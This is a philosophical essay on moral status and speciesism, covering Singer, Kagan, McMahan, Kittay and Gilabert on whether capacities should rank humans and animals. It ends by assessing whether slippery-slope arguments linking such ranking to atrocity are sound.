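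The two-level theory does not answer Tanner's objection either. If education made everyone an excellent moral theorist, the slope would no longer be slippery, and the grandfather would lose his protection even though nothing about him had changed.

### Disabled people as test cases

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, most philosophers who have argued about marginal cases used cognitively disabled people to test claims about animals or fetuses, and were not primarily concerned with how these people are treated.

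Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, finds comparing people like Sesha to animals morally repugnant. People have long likened disabled people to animals in order to neglect them, and she doesn't think a philosopher's good intentions remove the danger. She also accuses philosophers of writing confidently about lives they know little about. Sesha can't speak, but she loves music and returns the affection of the people around her, which a list of missing abilities leaves out. Kittay often says that everyone is some mother's child, and she thinks belonging to humanity is more like belonging to a family than like having a biological trait.

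Singer and McMahan reply that outrage doesn't show which premise is false. At a 2008 conference on cognitive disability, Singer pressed Kittay to name the morally important capacities that separate people with the most severe impairments from animals. If philosophers have underestimated Kittay's daughter, Sesha, they should correct their description of her, but the same question will arise about someone with fewer abilities. McMahan accepts that a parent has special reasons to care for her child and that strangers should respect the bond, but he denies that the bond raises the child's moral status.

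Singer mostly uses the comparison to raise the standing of animals. McMahan goes further, arguing that animals matter more than people suppose and that killing the most severely impaired humans is somewhat less seriously wrong than people suppose. Kittay's fear is hard to dismiss as mere offense when one of her opponents does lower the standing of some humans. But her idea of family may not justify drawing the line at our species. Many families include a dog, and if relationships give moral status, it is unclear why the dog's relationships shouldn't count.

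### Dignity without superiority

Kymlicka thinks that human rights would be better off without a dignity that raises people above animals. Gilabert agrees that dignity shouldn't raise people above animals, but he wants to keep the idea of dignity. He calls a theory "exclusionary" if it requires that whatever gives people dignity be absent in animals and make humans superior to them. An inclusive theory drops this requirement. During the French Revolution, Condorcet argued that women should take part in politics because they can reason about public matters as men can. It would have been cheating for an opponent to reply that reasoning couldn't be what mattered, since women had it too. Gilabert thinks people do the same when they find a dignity-giving trait in an animal and then decide that the trait never gave anyone dignity.

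He also thinks the contrast that matters for human rights is between a woman's standing as a person and her position as a servant or a foreigner, not between humans and animals. Her dignity takes priority over her social position.

Gilabert argues that a theory of interests can't replace the idea of dignity, because interests alone don't amount to rights. A man with failing kidneys has an extremely strong interest in his neighbor's spare kidney, but few people think he has a right to it. On Gilabert's account, an interest supports a right when it concerns the valuable capacities that give a being dignity, and when the demands it places on others are feasible and reasonable. Steven Pinker objects that talk of dignity is incoherent because people say both that slaves lack dignity and that slavery violates it. Gilabert replies that slaves have dignity as a status but lack the conditions of life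 that status requires.

He lists sentience, empathy, creativity and practical reasoning among the capacities that give a being dignity, and any one of them is enough. A woman who will never speak therefore has dignity, and so does a pig. He can thus answer the argument from marginal cases for every sentient human being, but only by giving up the claim that humans alone have dignity.

Gilabert's view runs into difficulty when not everyone can be saved. If a rescuer in a wildfire can save only a person or a dog, he thinks the person comes first, because human dignity involves "a greater array of valuable capacities". If the choice is between two people with very different capacities, he finds the comparison "odious" and wants no ranking. He admits that these judgments may conflict and doesn't resolve them. If the number of valuable capacities decides between a person and a dog, it is hard to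 see why it shouldn't also decide between two people when one has a profound disability. Gilabert could say that all dignity is equal and let the rescuer toss a coin between the person and the dog. Or he could count being human as a reason in itself, as Williams does, but that would bring back the species line.

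## The case for judging beings by their capacities

Gilabert takes valuable capacities into account when a rescuer has to choose between a person and a dog, but not when the choice is between two humans. Defenders of the capacities view see no good reason for that exception. People who worry about prejudice have some reason to like their view, because claims about capacities, unlike claims about noble blood, can be tested against evidence. But the view should worry people who fear slippery slopes, because it permits ranking beings, including humans.

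Singer thinks a being's capacities can affect how much it stands to lose, but never how much a loss of a given size matters morally. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, thinks capacities can affect both, so only Kagan ranks beings by moral worth.

### Like cases alike

James Rachels, who gave moral individualism its name, started from the principle, which he credited to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. In *Why Darwinians Should Support Equal Treatment for Other Great Apes*, Rachels (1993) explains that treating two individuals differently requires a difference between them that justifies it. Which differences are relevant depends on the treatment. Humans can have a right to higher education that chimpanzees lack, because chimpanzees can't read. But the ability to read is irrelevant to whether a chimpanzee should live freely or be safe from needless suffering. Clams can't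 act freely, so a right to liberty would make no sense for them, and nobody can torture an insect if insects feel no pain.

Rachels would compare a chimpanzee and a student separately for each kind of treatment, and they might be equals for one purpose and not for another. This method therefore doesn't require a single ranking of species. In an earlier essay, *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?*, he remarks that the method also keeps people from lumping all animals together.

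Rachels thought Darwin had removed the usual excuse for such lumping, that humans differ in kind from every other creature. He wrote that genes matter only because they make intelligent, social and emotional lives possible, and he didn't base his argument on the DNA that humans share with other apes. McMahan (2000), in *Animal Ethics*, similarly finds it unclear how features of a genome could matter morally apart from their effects on the creature that has it.

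Moral individualism can lower a being's protection as well as raise it. If beating a man is wrong because it hurts him, then beating a horse is wrong too if it hurts the horse as much. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, points out that Rachels also drew the opposite inference. If people may treat an animal in a certain way because it lacks some property, then, other things being equal, they may treat a human who lacks it in the same way. Many people think that an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system, deserves greater respect than a healthy chimpanzee. Rachels thought this was a mistake. McMahan largely agrees with him but admits that "almost everyone" disagrees with moral individualism on this point.

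One way to resist this argument is to appeal to what is normal for a species, as Machan did with his broken chairs. McMahan replies with a theological example. Suppose that all humans are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God, for some unexplained reason, creates one woman without the sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If the nature of her kind determines how others should treat her, God should send her to hell. Most people would expect a just God to judge her as an individual.

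Someone who defends drawing the moral line at species could answer that punishing a person for the faults of her kind is unjust, while protecting her because of her kind's strengths is merely generous. That seems a fair reply, but the same generosity could extend to other species.

The special reasons that McMahan grants to parents do little to justify drawing a moral line around the human species, because only the parents have them. If the bond among humans likewise gave reasons only to humans, moral Martians would have no direct reason to treat a profoundly impaired man better than an animal with a similar mind. They might spare him out of respect for his relatives, much as they might spare a pet out of respect for its owner.

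### Ten units against three

Suppose a vet on a remote farm has one dose of a painkiller that works on people and dogs. Without it, a dog will suffer ten units of pain over the next hour and a woman will suffer three. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure pain this way, but the example shows where Singer and Kagan disagree.

According to an Oxford University Press summary, Singer's rule for such conflicts is to relieve the greater suffering. The dog has ten units of pain and the woman has three, so the dog gets the dose. Kagan's approach multiplies each pain by the status of the one who feels it. If the woman's status is 1 and the dog's is 0.2, the dog's ten units count as two, which is less than the woman's three, so she gets the dose.

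If the dog's status were 0.3, the two claims would tie. At 0.2, the dog's pain would have to exceed fifteen units to outweigh the woman's three. If the dose were enough for two dogs, each in ten units of pain, their twenty units would count as four and the dogs would get it. This discount is therefore much weaker than a rule that humans always come first.

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Kagan (2018) calls the equal-weight position "unitarianism" because it recognizes only one moral status. A unitarian need not be a utilitarian like Singer. Someone who believes that innocent people have a right not to be harmed, even for a good cause, can be a unitarian by extending the same right to hens. Kagan thinks unitarianism makes it too easy to extend a moral theory from people to animals.

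His main argument for hierarchy has two premises. The first is that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and some beings have more of them than others. The second is that, unless something special prevents it, we should expect beings with more of those features to count for more. People have richer mental lives than dogs, and dogs than fish, so people should count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish.

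The second premise is doubtful. People often qualify for the same standing despite having the relevant ability to different degrees. A woman who understands the tax code twice as well as her neighbor still has one vote, and an excellent driver has no more right to the road than a competent one. Kagan would say that something special explains these cases, and perhaps it does, but it is hard to see why we should expect greater capacities to make someone count for more in the first place. Willem van der Deijl and a co-author dispute two of Kagan's central premises, including his view of what moral standing ultimately depends on.

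Singer has a further reason for not weighing interests by capacities. According to Bonnie Steinbock's *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, he allows that intelligence might not be evenly distributed among races or between the sexes. He doesn't want equality to depend on research into this, so he treats it as a rule for weighing interests, not a description of people. Steinbock asks what then supports the claim that all humans are equal, since they plainly differ in intelligence and virtue. She thinks animals differ from people in ways that could matter morally. Singer's approach leaves him with less to say about why interests deserve equal weight, but it protects people regardless of how they score on intelligence tests.

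Another objection to Kagan is that he counts the same capacities twice. Suppose that dying would cost the woman 40 units of good life and the dog 8, because her life has more in it. Singer can already favor saving her by five to one. If someone then multiplies the dog's loss by 0.2, it falls to 1.6 and her advantage grows to twenty-five to one. The philosopher Nicolas Delon accepts that a being's capacity for welfare can affect what others owe it, but thinks the same capacity can't also determine how much its interests count. A defender of hierarchy could answer that the range of a being's experience determines the size of its interests, while its self-awareness determines their weight. That would avoid double counting, but it wouldn't explain why self-awareness should make an equally painful toothache matter more.

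Kagan worries that people will use hierarchy to excuse the way they treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". But lower status excuses less than they might expect. If a hen suffers ten units so that a diner can have one extra unit of pleasure, a status of 0.2 still leaves the hen's claim twice as strong as the diner's. At 0.05, the diner's claim is stronger. Nobody knows how to measure the correct status, and diners who choose it themselves will presumably choose a low one.

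### Why death may be worse for a person

Equal consideration doesn't make all deaths equally bad, because beings may lose different amounts when they die. The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer (2011) examines this argument in *Taking Life*. Suppose a farmer kills a contented pig painlessly and breeds another to take its place. If only the total amount of pleasure in the world matters, the farmer seems to have done no harm.

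Few people would say that a farmer who killed his neighbor could make up for it by fathering a child. Singer explains this by the neighbor's plans and hopes, which her death frustrates and a new baby can't fulfill. On this view, a being with no idea of its own future loses less from a painless death, though it can suffer as much as anyone while it is alive.

McMahan's account in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) doesn't require plans. He asks readers to imagine being twenty with a disease that will kill them painlessly in five years. A treatment would give them sixty more happy years, but it would erase their memories and radically change their characters and values. Many people hesitate to accept it, even though they would live fifty-five years longer. McMahan infers that part of what people care about in their own survival is being psychologically connected, through memory, intention and character,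 to the person who will live those years.

He therefore measures the harm of death by estimating the good that the future would have contained, then discounting it for weak connections between the being who dies and the one who would have enjoyed that future. Suppose a twenty-year-old would lose 60 units of good, with a connection of 0.9, so her loss comes to 54. A newborn would lose 80 units, but with a connection of only 0.1, so its loss comes to 8. For a cow with 10 units ahead of her and the same connection as the newborn, the loss is 1. These figures are also invented, but they show how death could be a greater misfortune for a young woman than for a newborn who loses more years.

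McMahan is measuring what the victim has at stake, though the calculation looks like Kagan's multiplication. Any animal with the woman's psychology and prospects would have as much at stake as she does. The account also gives no reason to discount the cow's present pain, which doesn't depend on any connection to her later self.

McMahan treats the killing of persons differently from the killing of other beings. Once someone's psychological capacities pass a threshold, killing him fails to give him the respect owed equally to every person, however many years he had left. This avoids the implication that killing a man of eighty-five is much less wrong than killing his granddaughter, which would follow if the harm of death determined how wrong a murder was. Below the threshold, the wrongness of killing varies with the victim's interest in living. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*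 notes that he later considered a rising scale of status below the threshold, with full status at the top.

### A test for a legitimate distinction

Rachels's principle and McMahan's use of it suggest a test. A distinction between beings is legitimate if it meets three conditions:

1. The difference is real.
2. It bears on the interest at stake.
3. Those who draw the distinction apply it alike, whatever group a being belongs to.

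Voting is the easiest case. After Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked her with *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which suggested that her reasoning would also give animals rights. In *All Animals are Equal*, Singer considers the reply that women can make rational decisions as well as men can, while dogs can't understand what voting means. He thinks this reply is correct but incomplete. Excluding women fails the first condition because the supposed difference isn't real, while excluding dogs meets all three if the same rule applies to humans.

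A rule can easily break the third condition while appearing to meet the other two. In 1898 Louisiana required voters to pass a literacy or property test, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote at the start of 1867, before Black men there had the vote. Some applicants couldn't read, and reading arguably helps people vote well, but officials excused illiterate white men and turned away illiterate Black men.

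Applied strictly, the same condition implies that an adult who can't understand an election has no more claim to a vote than a dog. A legislature might still give every adult a vote because it doesn't trust officials to run the test fairly. That is a sensible precaution against abuse, but it doesn't show that the adult has a stronger claim to a vote than the dog.

With pain relief, most of the abilities that people are proud of fail the second condition. Knowing algebra doesn't make a burn hurt more. But some differences do matter. Singer observes that a slap that would hurt a baby may barely bother a horse, whose skin is thicker. Understanding can also increase or reduce suffering. A woman who learns that she needs surgery next month may dread it for weeks, which a dog would not. But a nurse can tell her that an injection will be over in a second, and a vet can't explain this to a frightened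 dog.

Kagan would have a fair objection to the second condition. He thinks a woman's capacities give her a status that affects the weight of all her interests, including her interest in not being burned, even if those capacities don't change how the burn feels. So the test isn't neutral between him and Singer. But it does require Kagan to explain how the importance of a pain can depend on capacities that don't affect how it feels.

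The test is hardest to accept when it is applied to killing. Most people can look forward to next summer and most fish can't, which plausibly affects how much each loses by dying. But if this ability counts for every being, a human who lacks it also gets less protection, which is the argument from marginal cases again. According to McMahan, moral individualism implies that if someone may kill an animal that is nobody's pet to save several people, he may also kill a human who has no family or friends, and whose capacities are no higher than the animal's, for the same purpose.

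### What makes a distinction wrong

Irrelevance alone doesn't seem bad enough to explain why discrimination is wrong, though people usually assume that it does. A café owner who hires only Capricorns is foolish, but it would be odd to class him with one who hires only white people. People can also use a relevant trait for a bad reason. Suppose a landlord turns away every applicant with a short credit history, immigrant or not, because he hopes to keep immigrants out. Credit history is real and bears on whether a tenant will pay the rent, so the rule could pass the three-part test. In *The Substantive Principle of Equal Treatment*, Shin (2009) addresses this kind of problem by looking for a limit on people's reasons for singling others out for worse treatment, beyond the formal requirement to treat like cases alike.

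Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, or treats them as having less moral worth. Whether a distinction demeans depends on its history and setting. Seating schoolchildren by race is demeaning even if the chairs are identical, but seating them by surname is not. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. On his account, refusing a woman a job because of her sex is bad mainly because it leaves her and others worse off than they should be.

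Hellman's account explains why ranking people can be wrong even when it does them no material harm. It is less useful for deciding which beings people may rank. Demeaning someone means treating her as lower than she is, so we need to know a being's worth before we can tell whether a practice demeans it. Kagan could say that giving a hen's pain a fraction of the weight of a woman's demeans the hen no more than a low grade demeans a student who earned it.

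Lippert-Rasmussen's account extends more naturally to hens, because a cage makes a hen worse off whether or not she has any idea of her worth. But a justified distinction can also make someone worse off, as when a medical school fails a dangerous student. Someone has to weigh the harms, and the dispute between Singer and Kagan is about whether a hen's harm should get its full weight. Both theories of discrimination work best when everyone already accepts that the beings in question are equals.

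### Ranking people, and beings above people

If dogs have a higher status than fish because of their greater capacities, the same reasoning seems to rank people, since some people plan better, understand more or feel more deeply than others. Kagan calls this "the problem of normal variation". It is the most important objection to graded status here because a theory that ranks ordinary adults looks like the first step of the slippery slope.

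Kagan offers two replies. One is that ordinary adults differ so little, compared with the gap between a person and a fly, that people can ignore the differences in practice. He mostly finds this good enough, but recognizes that others won't, since it implies that some people count for slightly less.

His other reply, which he calls *practical realism*, is that we should choose moral rules that suit real people, with their limited knowledge and motivation. People couldn't reliably sort beings into twenty levels of status, and the more levels there were, the more mistakes they would make. Kagan guesses that the best rules would contain about half a dozen levels at most. As an illustration, he puts dolphins and great apes just below persons, then dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish, reptiles and most birds, and finally insects. With so few levels, all ordinary adults would have the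 same status, even though their capacities differ.

People would normally assign an animal a status level based on its species, because nobody can test every animal. Kagan allows exceptions for individuals that are obviously different from the rest of their species. If a golden retriever somehow gained the ability to talk and plan for the future, it would have the status of a person.

This differs greatly from strict moral individualism. Assigning a pig to a level because of what pigs are usually like is similar to charging a careful young man more for car insurance because young men usually drive badly. The young man has a complaint even if the insurer's statistics are sound. An unusually clever pig would have a similar complaint, unless someone noticed how clever it was.

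Kagan accepts that humans with severe cognitive impairments may have a lower status than other people. But he thinks they rank above animals with similar minds because they could have been persons, a fact he calls *modal personhood*. He adds that the best rules might lower status only in the most extreme and unmistakable cases. Or they might raise the status of all these humans, if people proved unable to follow rules that treated them as no better than animals with similar minds. He doesn't claim that every human being would end up equal.

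Practical realism treats ordinary adults as equals because the people applying the rules can't sort them well enough by capacity. This is an uncomfortable basis for equality, since a cheap and accurate brain scan might make such sorting possible. Kagan doubts that anyone could ever manage many more levels of status, or that more than one would apply to ordinary adults, but he grants that the number depends partly on our abilities. Tanner's complaint against Carruthers applies here too, because a person could lose her equal standing without changing at all.

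Opponents of ranking can also appeal to practical realism. If moral rules should suit people as they are, they should take account of greed and cruelty as well as ignorance. If officials always found reasons to move more people down once a society had put some humans on a lower level, the best rules might put every human on one level, however much their capacities differ. Kagan admits that practical realism could in principle lead to a single status for all beings with moral standing, though he thinks this would underestimate our ability to tell a person from a fish. A defender of the slippery-slope argument can accept that we have this ability, but has to show that people can't be trusted with it.

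If moral status comes in degrees, some beings could also rank above us. Suppose a being with far greater capacities had five times a person's status. Its three units of pain would then count for more than a woman's ten, putting her in the same position as the dog. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* illustrates the danger with a runaway trolley. Most people would divert it away from one human even if that killed five sheep. Beings as far above us as we are above sheep might divert a trolley toward five of us to save one of their own.

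Kagan finds the possibility of superior beings humbling but not unacceptable. Nicholas Agar thinks people have good reason not to create them by enhancing humans, because ordinary humans would then become the worst off. Ingmar Persson thinks Agar is biased toward humans, and argues that we would have no moral complaint if the superior beings treated us only as morality allowed. Someone who accepted graded status for animals would find it awkward to side with Agar on the ground that being outranked is unpleasant, because the same objection could be made on behalf of sheep.

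Singer's principle avoids this result for pain, since three units of pain count the same whoever feels them. It doesn't make every rescue equally important, because a superior being with a thousand good years ahead might lose more by dying than a human would. McMahan's threshold could help, because if everyone above it has equal status, no mind, however brilliant, can outrank an ordinary person. But Kagan doubts that the range of ordinary human capacities is special enough for status to level off there.

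His own reply to the problem of normal variation may also fail if superior beings are the judges. He defends equality among people on the grounds that human judges can manage only a few levels of status. Superior beings might manage hundreds, so by the same reasoning the best rules for them could rank one ordinary person above another.

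## What a slippery-slope argument has to prove

Kagan thinks people could live with about half a dozen levels of moral status, while Carruthers expects them to abuse any rule that denies basic rights to babies or senile people. They disagree partly about how people would behave, and a slippery-slope argument can't settle that without evidence. Introductory logic books often call the slippery slope a fallacy. Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, finds this odd because people rely on good arguments of this kind all the time, such as when they warn a friend against cocaine.

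LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, compares two warnings. A counselor tells Bob, an alcoholic who has been sober for two years, not to have even one drink at an office party. Someone else warns two devoted parents that if they leave their children with a sitter and go out for dinner, they will end up spending the college fund on a cruise around the world. Both warnings start from a harmless act and predict a series of small steps to a bad end. The counselor's warning is convincing because she knows what happened the other times Bob tried to have just one drink, while nobody has similar evidence about parents who go out for dinner.

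### The conditions of a sound argument

Mayo builds on a 1985 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Schauer contrasted the "instant case", a proposal that seems tolerable in itself, with the "danger case", an intolerable decision that the proposal makes more likely. Mayo adds that a series of intermediate cases must connect the two. Dropping a vase onto concrete involves no such series, so in this vocabulary it is a cliff rather than a slope.

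Someone who uses a causal slope argument against ranking therefore has to show what would move a society from each step to the next, and how likely each move is. The outcome must also be bad, and nobody disputes that atrocity is. Finally, the first step must raise the risk above what it would otherwise have been, a condition people often forget. If a government would have massacred a minority whether or not its farmers kept pigs, keeping pigs didn't increase the danger to the minority.

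Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, makes this condition part of his definition. He says a slippery slope exists whenever a decision that someone might like ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about" a decision she opposes. These others may be voters, judges or officials with different values, who may draw the line somewhere else. They don't need to be a majority if they hold the swing votes. So it isn't enough to object, as people often do, that if we can tell two cases apart today, we will still be able to tomorrow.

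Another objection is that clear guidelines will keep intelligent professionals from doing wrong. Colwell, in *Slippery Slopes, Moral Slides and Human Nature*, replies that students who plagiarize almost always know that it is wrong. He cites a survey of 99 large graduate departments in which nearly a third of the faculty who responded said they had observed plagiarism by students. So knowing that something is wrong doesn't always stop people from doing it. But a slippery-slope argument also has to show that an earlier, more innocent act led to the wrongdoing, and the survey doesn't show that.

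### How one step could lead to the next

Volokh considers a law requiring people to register their guns, which some gun owners fear will lead to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two of them fairly plausible. With a register, the police would know which houses to search, and they might also have legal grounds for searching them. Both could happen without anyone changing their mind about guns, because registration makes confiscation easier for people who already want it.

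Sorting people can make later abuses easier in the same way. Suppose a health ministry compiles a list of everyone with a hereditary disability. A later government that wanted to sterilize these people would know where to find them. But a ministry that valued everyone equally might compile the same list to provide better care, so this danger comes from sorting people, whether or not anyone ranks them. It still matters for the capacities view, because applying that view to humans requires some sorting.

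*Precedent* is a different mechanism, in which each decision helps justify the next. Suppose a court lets a hospital put a man with a profound intellectual disability at the bottom of its transplant list because his life matters less than other patients' lives. A second hospital cites the ruling to move down a woman with a milder disability, and a third cites her case. Each judge stays close to the previous decision, but together they may go much further than the first judge intended. *Slippery Slope Arguments* attributes this account of judicial slopes to Schauer, among others. Precedent can also raise a being's status, since a court that has recognized the rights of one captive monkey may find it harder to refuse the next.

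The transplant cases also depend on a *vague boundary*, since no obvious point separates a profound disability from a milder one. Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguishes two objections in such cases. In a *horrible-result* argument, the objection is to what is at the bottom of the slope. Some opponents of in vitro fertilization, for example, fear that scientists will be allowed to experiment on embryos for longer and longer, until they are experimenting on developed ones. In an *arbitrary-result* argument, the objection is to the slope itself. Someone might object to ranking, for instance, because no score on a test of foresight could mark the exact point at which someone becomes a person.

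That is probably true, but a speed limit is just as arbitrary and still works. A vague boundary becomes more dangerous when the people who enforce it have a reason to move it, as a hospital does if it is short of organs or money.

There is some experimental evidence that judgments about one case affect judgments about similar ones. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an experiment in which Adam Corner and colleagues asked people whether an area of countryside deserved special status for its natural beauty, based on how many species of wild animals lived there. A significant number of those who had said no changed their minds when they learned that an area with a similar number of species had received the status. Counting species is much easier than judging whether two patients are alike in morally relevant ways, so the result may not apply to decisions about the transplant list.

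When most people talk about slippery slopes, they have *changed attitudes* in mind. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, an installment of the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh suggests that people often take a law's existence as a sign that the reasons behind it are sound, and may then accept other laws that rest on the same reasons. He adds that the effect depends on what they think those reasons are.

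People can draw different lessons from a practice that ranks some beings below others. A girl who grows up where farmers may legally keep hens in small cages might conclude that birds don't matter much, which is bad for other birds but doesn't threaten any human. She might instead conclude that less intelligent beings don't matter much, which could threaten her intellectually disabled brother. Or she might conclude that the strong may do as they like, which could threaten almost anyone. Anyone who argues that treating hens this way leads people to mistreat humans has to show that many people draw one of the broader lessons.

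People can also lose track of how far their attitudes have moved. Williams gives the example of the forger Han van Meegeren. Experts accepted his fake Vermeers even as the fakes got worse. Williams takes his explanation from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that the experts compared each new picture with a group of supposed Vermeers that already included earlier fakes. A ministry that judges each cut in disabled people's care only against the previous year's care could make the same mistake. It would do better to compare their care with everyone else's.

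The last mechanism is a *shift of power*. Volokh notes that if registration discouraged people from buying guns, there would eventually be fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Ranking people can shift power much more directly, because those who lose the vote or the right to hold office find it harder to resist later measures. After Louisiana stopped most Black men from voting, those men could no longer vote out the legislators responsible. This mechanism is a strong reason to fear ranking humans, but a much weaker reason to fear ranking animals, which have no votes to lose.

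### Multiplying the steps

Even a plausible mechanism may not operate every time. Suppose the first hospital has put its disabled patient at the bottom of the list, and five more things would have to happen before the country reached mass killing:

1. Other hospitals adopt the rule.
2. They extend it to people with milder disabilities.
3. The legislature removes these people's legal protections.
4. Institutions let them die to save money.
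5. Staff begin to kill them.

If each step has a probability of 0.8 given that the previous one has happened, the probability of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Each step is likely, but the country has about a two-in-three chance of stopping before the end. For the whole series to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of about 0.87. The result also depends heavily on guesswork. Nobody could show that the right figure for each step was 0.8 rather than 0.7, but using 0.7 gives the whole series a probability of only 0.17.

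This calculation weakens the claim that the first step makes the last one inevitable, but it doesn't show that the first step is safe. A one-in-three chance of mass killing would be an overwhelming reason to leave the transplant list alone, and so would a one-in-a-hundred chance. But however terrible the predicted outcome, the argument still needs evidence that the first step could lead to it. As LaFollette observes, nobody would stop educating the poor because someone claimed that it might lead to a nuclear meltdown.

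The figure of 0.33 also includes any risk the country would face without the hospital's rule. A critic of the hospital should argue only about the risk the rule adds. If the chance of such killing is 30 percent without the rule and 33 percent with it, the rule adds three percentage points.

### Counting the societies that didn't commit atrocities

Most people who warn against ranking don't estimate the steps one by one. They look at past atrocities and notice that the killers nearly always ranked their victims first. Invented figures show what this can and can't tell them. Suppose that atrocities occur in 2 percent of societies, that 95 percent of those societies ranked people beforehand, and that 60 percent of the others ranked people too. For 1,000 societies, the numbers are:

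| | Atrocity | No atrocity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked people | 19 | 588 | 607 |
| Did not rank people | 1 | 392 | 393 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 607 societies that ranked people, only 19, or about 3 percent, went on to commit an atrocity. Of the 393 societies that didn't rank people, one committed an atrocity, or about 0.25 percent. The risk was therefore about twelve times as high in the ranking societies. A historian who studied only the 20 atrocities would find ranking in 19 of them and might wrongly think that ranking almost always leads to atrocity.

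We can use the 3 percent to judge what to expect of a particular society that ranks people. Because the figure is so low, a long list of ranking societies without atrocities wouldn't refute the argument. The twelvefold difference is a reason to think ranking might be well worth preventing, just as smoking is well worth avoiding even though most smokers never get lung cancer.

Neither result proves that ranking *causes* atrocity, because something else might cause both. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 societies are conquerors, and 190 of these rank people. One in ten conquering societies commits an atrocity whether it ranks people or not, which gives 19 atrocities among the 190 and 1 among the other 10. The 800 peaceful societies, of which 417 rank people, commit none. These figures produce the same table, although ranking makes no difference to any society's risk. Societies that rank people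 commit atrocities more often only because they are more often conquerors.

The order of events can also mislead, because ranking can come before an atrocity without causing it. Leaders who have already decided to seize their neighbors' land may start calling those neighbors inferior to make the seizure look respectable. The ranking would then be a useful warning sign, but suppressing it might not protect the neighbors.

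To show that ranking causes atrocity, researchers would need to compare societies that are otherwise similar and find evidence that one of the mechanisms was at work. This is difficult for the ranking of people and harder for the ranking of animals, because nearly every known society has ranked animals below people. Without a large group of societies that didn't, nobody can calculate how much higher the risk is in those that did. At best, researchers can compare people or societies that see a larger gap in worth between humans and animals with those that see a smaller one.

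### Burgess on the Nazi comparison

Most arguments that invoke the Nazis don't attempt any of this. Burgess (1993), in *The great slippery-slope argument*, examined the warning that accepting voluntary euthanasia would lead to "a Nazi-style slide into genocide". He accepted that some slippery-slope arguments are sound, but found that the typical versions of this one badly lack logical rigor and the support they need from social history and psychology.

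The same criticism applies to anyone who argues that the Nazis ranked people and then murdered millions, so ranking leads to mass murder. They are looking at one of the 20 atrocities and ignoring the 588 societies that ranked people without committing one. They also leave out everything that happened between the ranking and the murders, which the argument was supposed to explain.

Some people who reject the Nazi comparison also treat Nazi Germany as too peculiar to teach anyone else much. Wright (2000) gives the best reply in *Peter Singer and the Lessons of the German Euthanasia Program*. German doctors killed more than 100,000 patients in the euthanasia program, and he argues that if the program developed out of the country's intellectual culture, it was not a unique horror. People who hold similar ideas elsewhere would then have reason to study it. Colwell adds that no science of human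 nature is precise enough to predict moral decline, so historical comparisons may be the best guide available.

These are good reasons to look closely at the German case, but they don't answer Burgess. A single case can show that ranking can lead to murder, but not how often it does, or whether the murders would have happened anyway for other reasons. Burgess also tried to identify the likely causes of genocide and the more modest fears that are legitimate, so he wasn't recommending complacency. A better version of the argument would have to do roughly the same.

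### LaFollette's doubts about slope arguments in general

LaFollette would prefer people to stop using slippery-slope arguments in moral and political debate altogether. He thinks anyone with good evidence should simply present it. For example, someone who opposes a speed limit of 90 miles an hour can cite the deaths that followed earlier increases. Adding a slippery-slope argument does nothing to strengthen that evidence, and without evidence such an argument mainly appeals to people's fears.

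He also thinks these arguments persuade mostly those who already dislike the first step. *And the Next Thing You Know* gives this some support. It reports studies in which conservatives rated slippery-slope arguments as more logical than liberals did, even about ordinary matters such as breaking a diet. If the same argument seems stronger to some people than to others, its persuasiveness is a poor measure of the risk.

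The best reply is that people often have to decide before anyone has counted the deaths. No legislature can look up what happened the last ten times a modern country gave some of its citizens a lower moral status under similar conditions. But it may know that the officials in charge are short of money and that the people affected couldn't vote them out. This evidence is weaker than a statistical record but much better than a vague fear. In *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, a review of the philosopher's book, van der Burg (1993) reports Walton's view that a slope argument can sometimes reasonably shift the burden of proof. Critics could then ask the legislature to show that its safeguards would work before it lowered anyone's status, without having to prove that disaster was coming.

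LaFollette's most serious charge is that slope arguments protect existing injustices. In 1846 a prominent American preacher warned that if enslaved people gained their freedom, Black men might become legislators, judges and even governors. His prediction was fairly accurate, since Black men were sitting in Southern legislatures within 25 years, but he was wrong to think this a terrible outcome. Some slopes lead to better outcomes, and people who fear every slope will miss them.

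This charge is awkward for defenders of the species line, who warn against changing a boundary that already exists. Critics of ranking want to change that boundary, so nobody can accuse them of using the slope to protect present arrangements. But people ranked animals below themselves long ago, so these critics are asking them to reverse the first step, not to refuse it. Even if that step did make atrocity more likely, reversing it now might not undo the effect, because the old stereotypes of animals could outlast the ranking.

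### When slopes run in opposite directions

LaFollette points out that failing to act can also start people down a slope. This is the main difficulty in choosing between the ranking and blurring versions of the argument. Suppose a country is deciding whether to give chimpanzees a legal right not to be used in harmful experiments. One side fears that refusing will preserve a low class that officials can push despised people into. The other fears that agreeing will encourage officials to compare disabled people with chimpanzees and lower disabled people's status.

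Neither side can win just by describing its own slope, however frightening. If the mere possibility of a terrible enough outcome were sufficient reason not to act, as some people argue, the country could neither protect chimpanzees nor leave them unprotected. A general presumption against change would favor leaving them unprotected, but only because they happen to be unprotected now.

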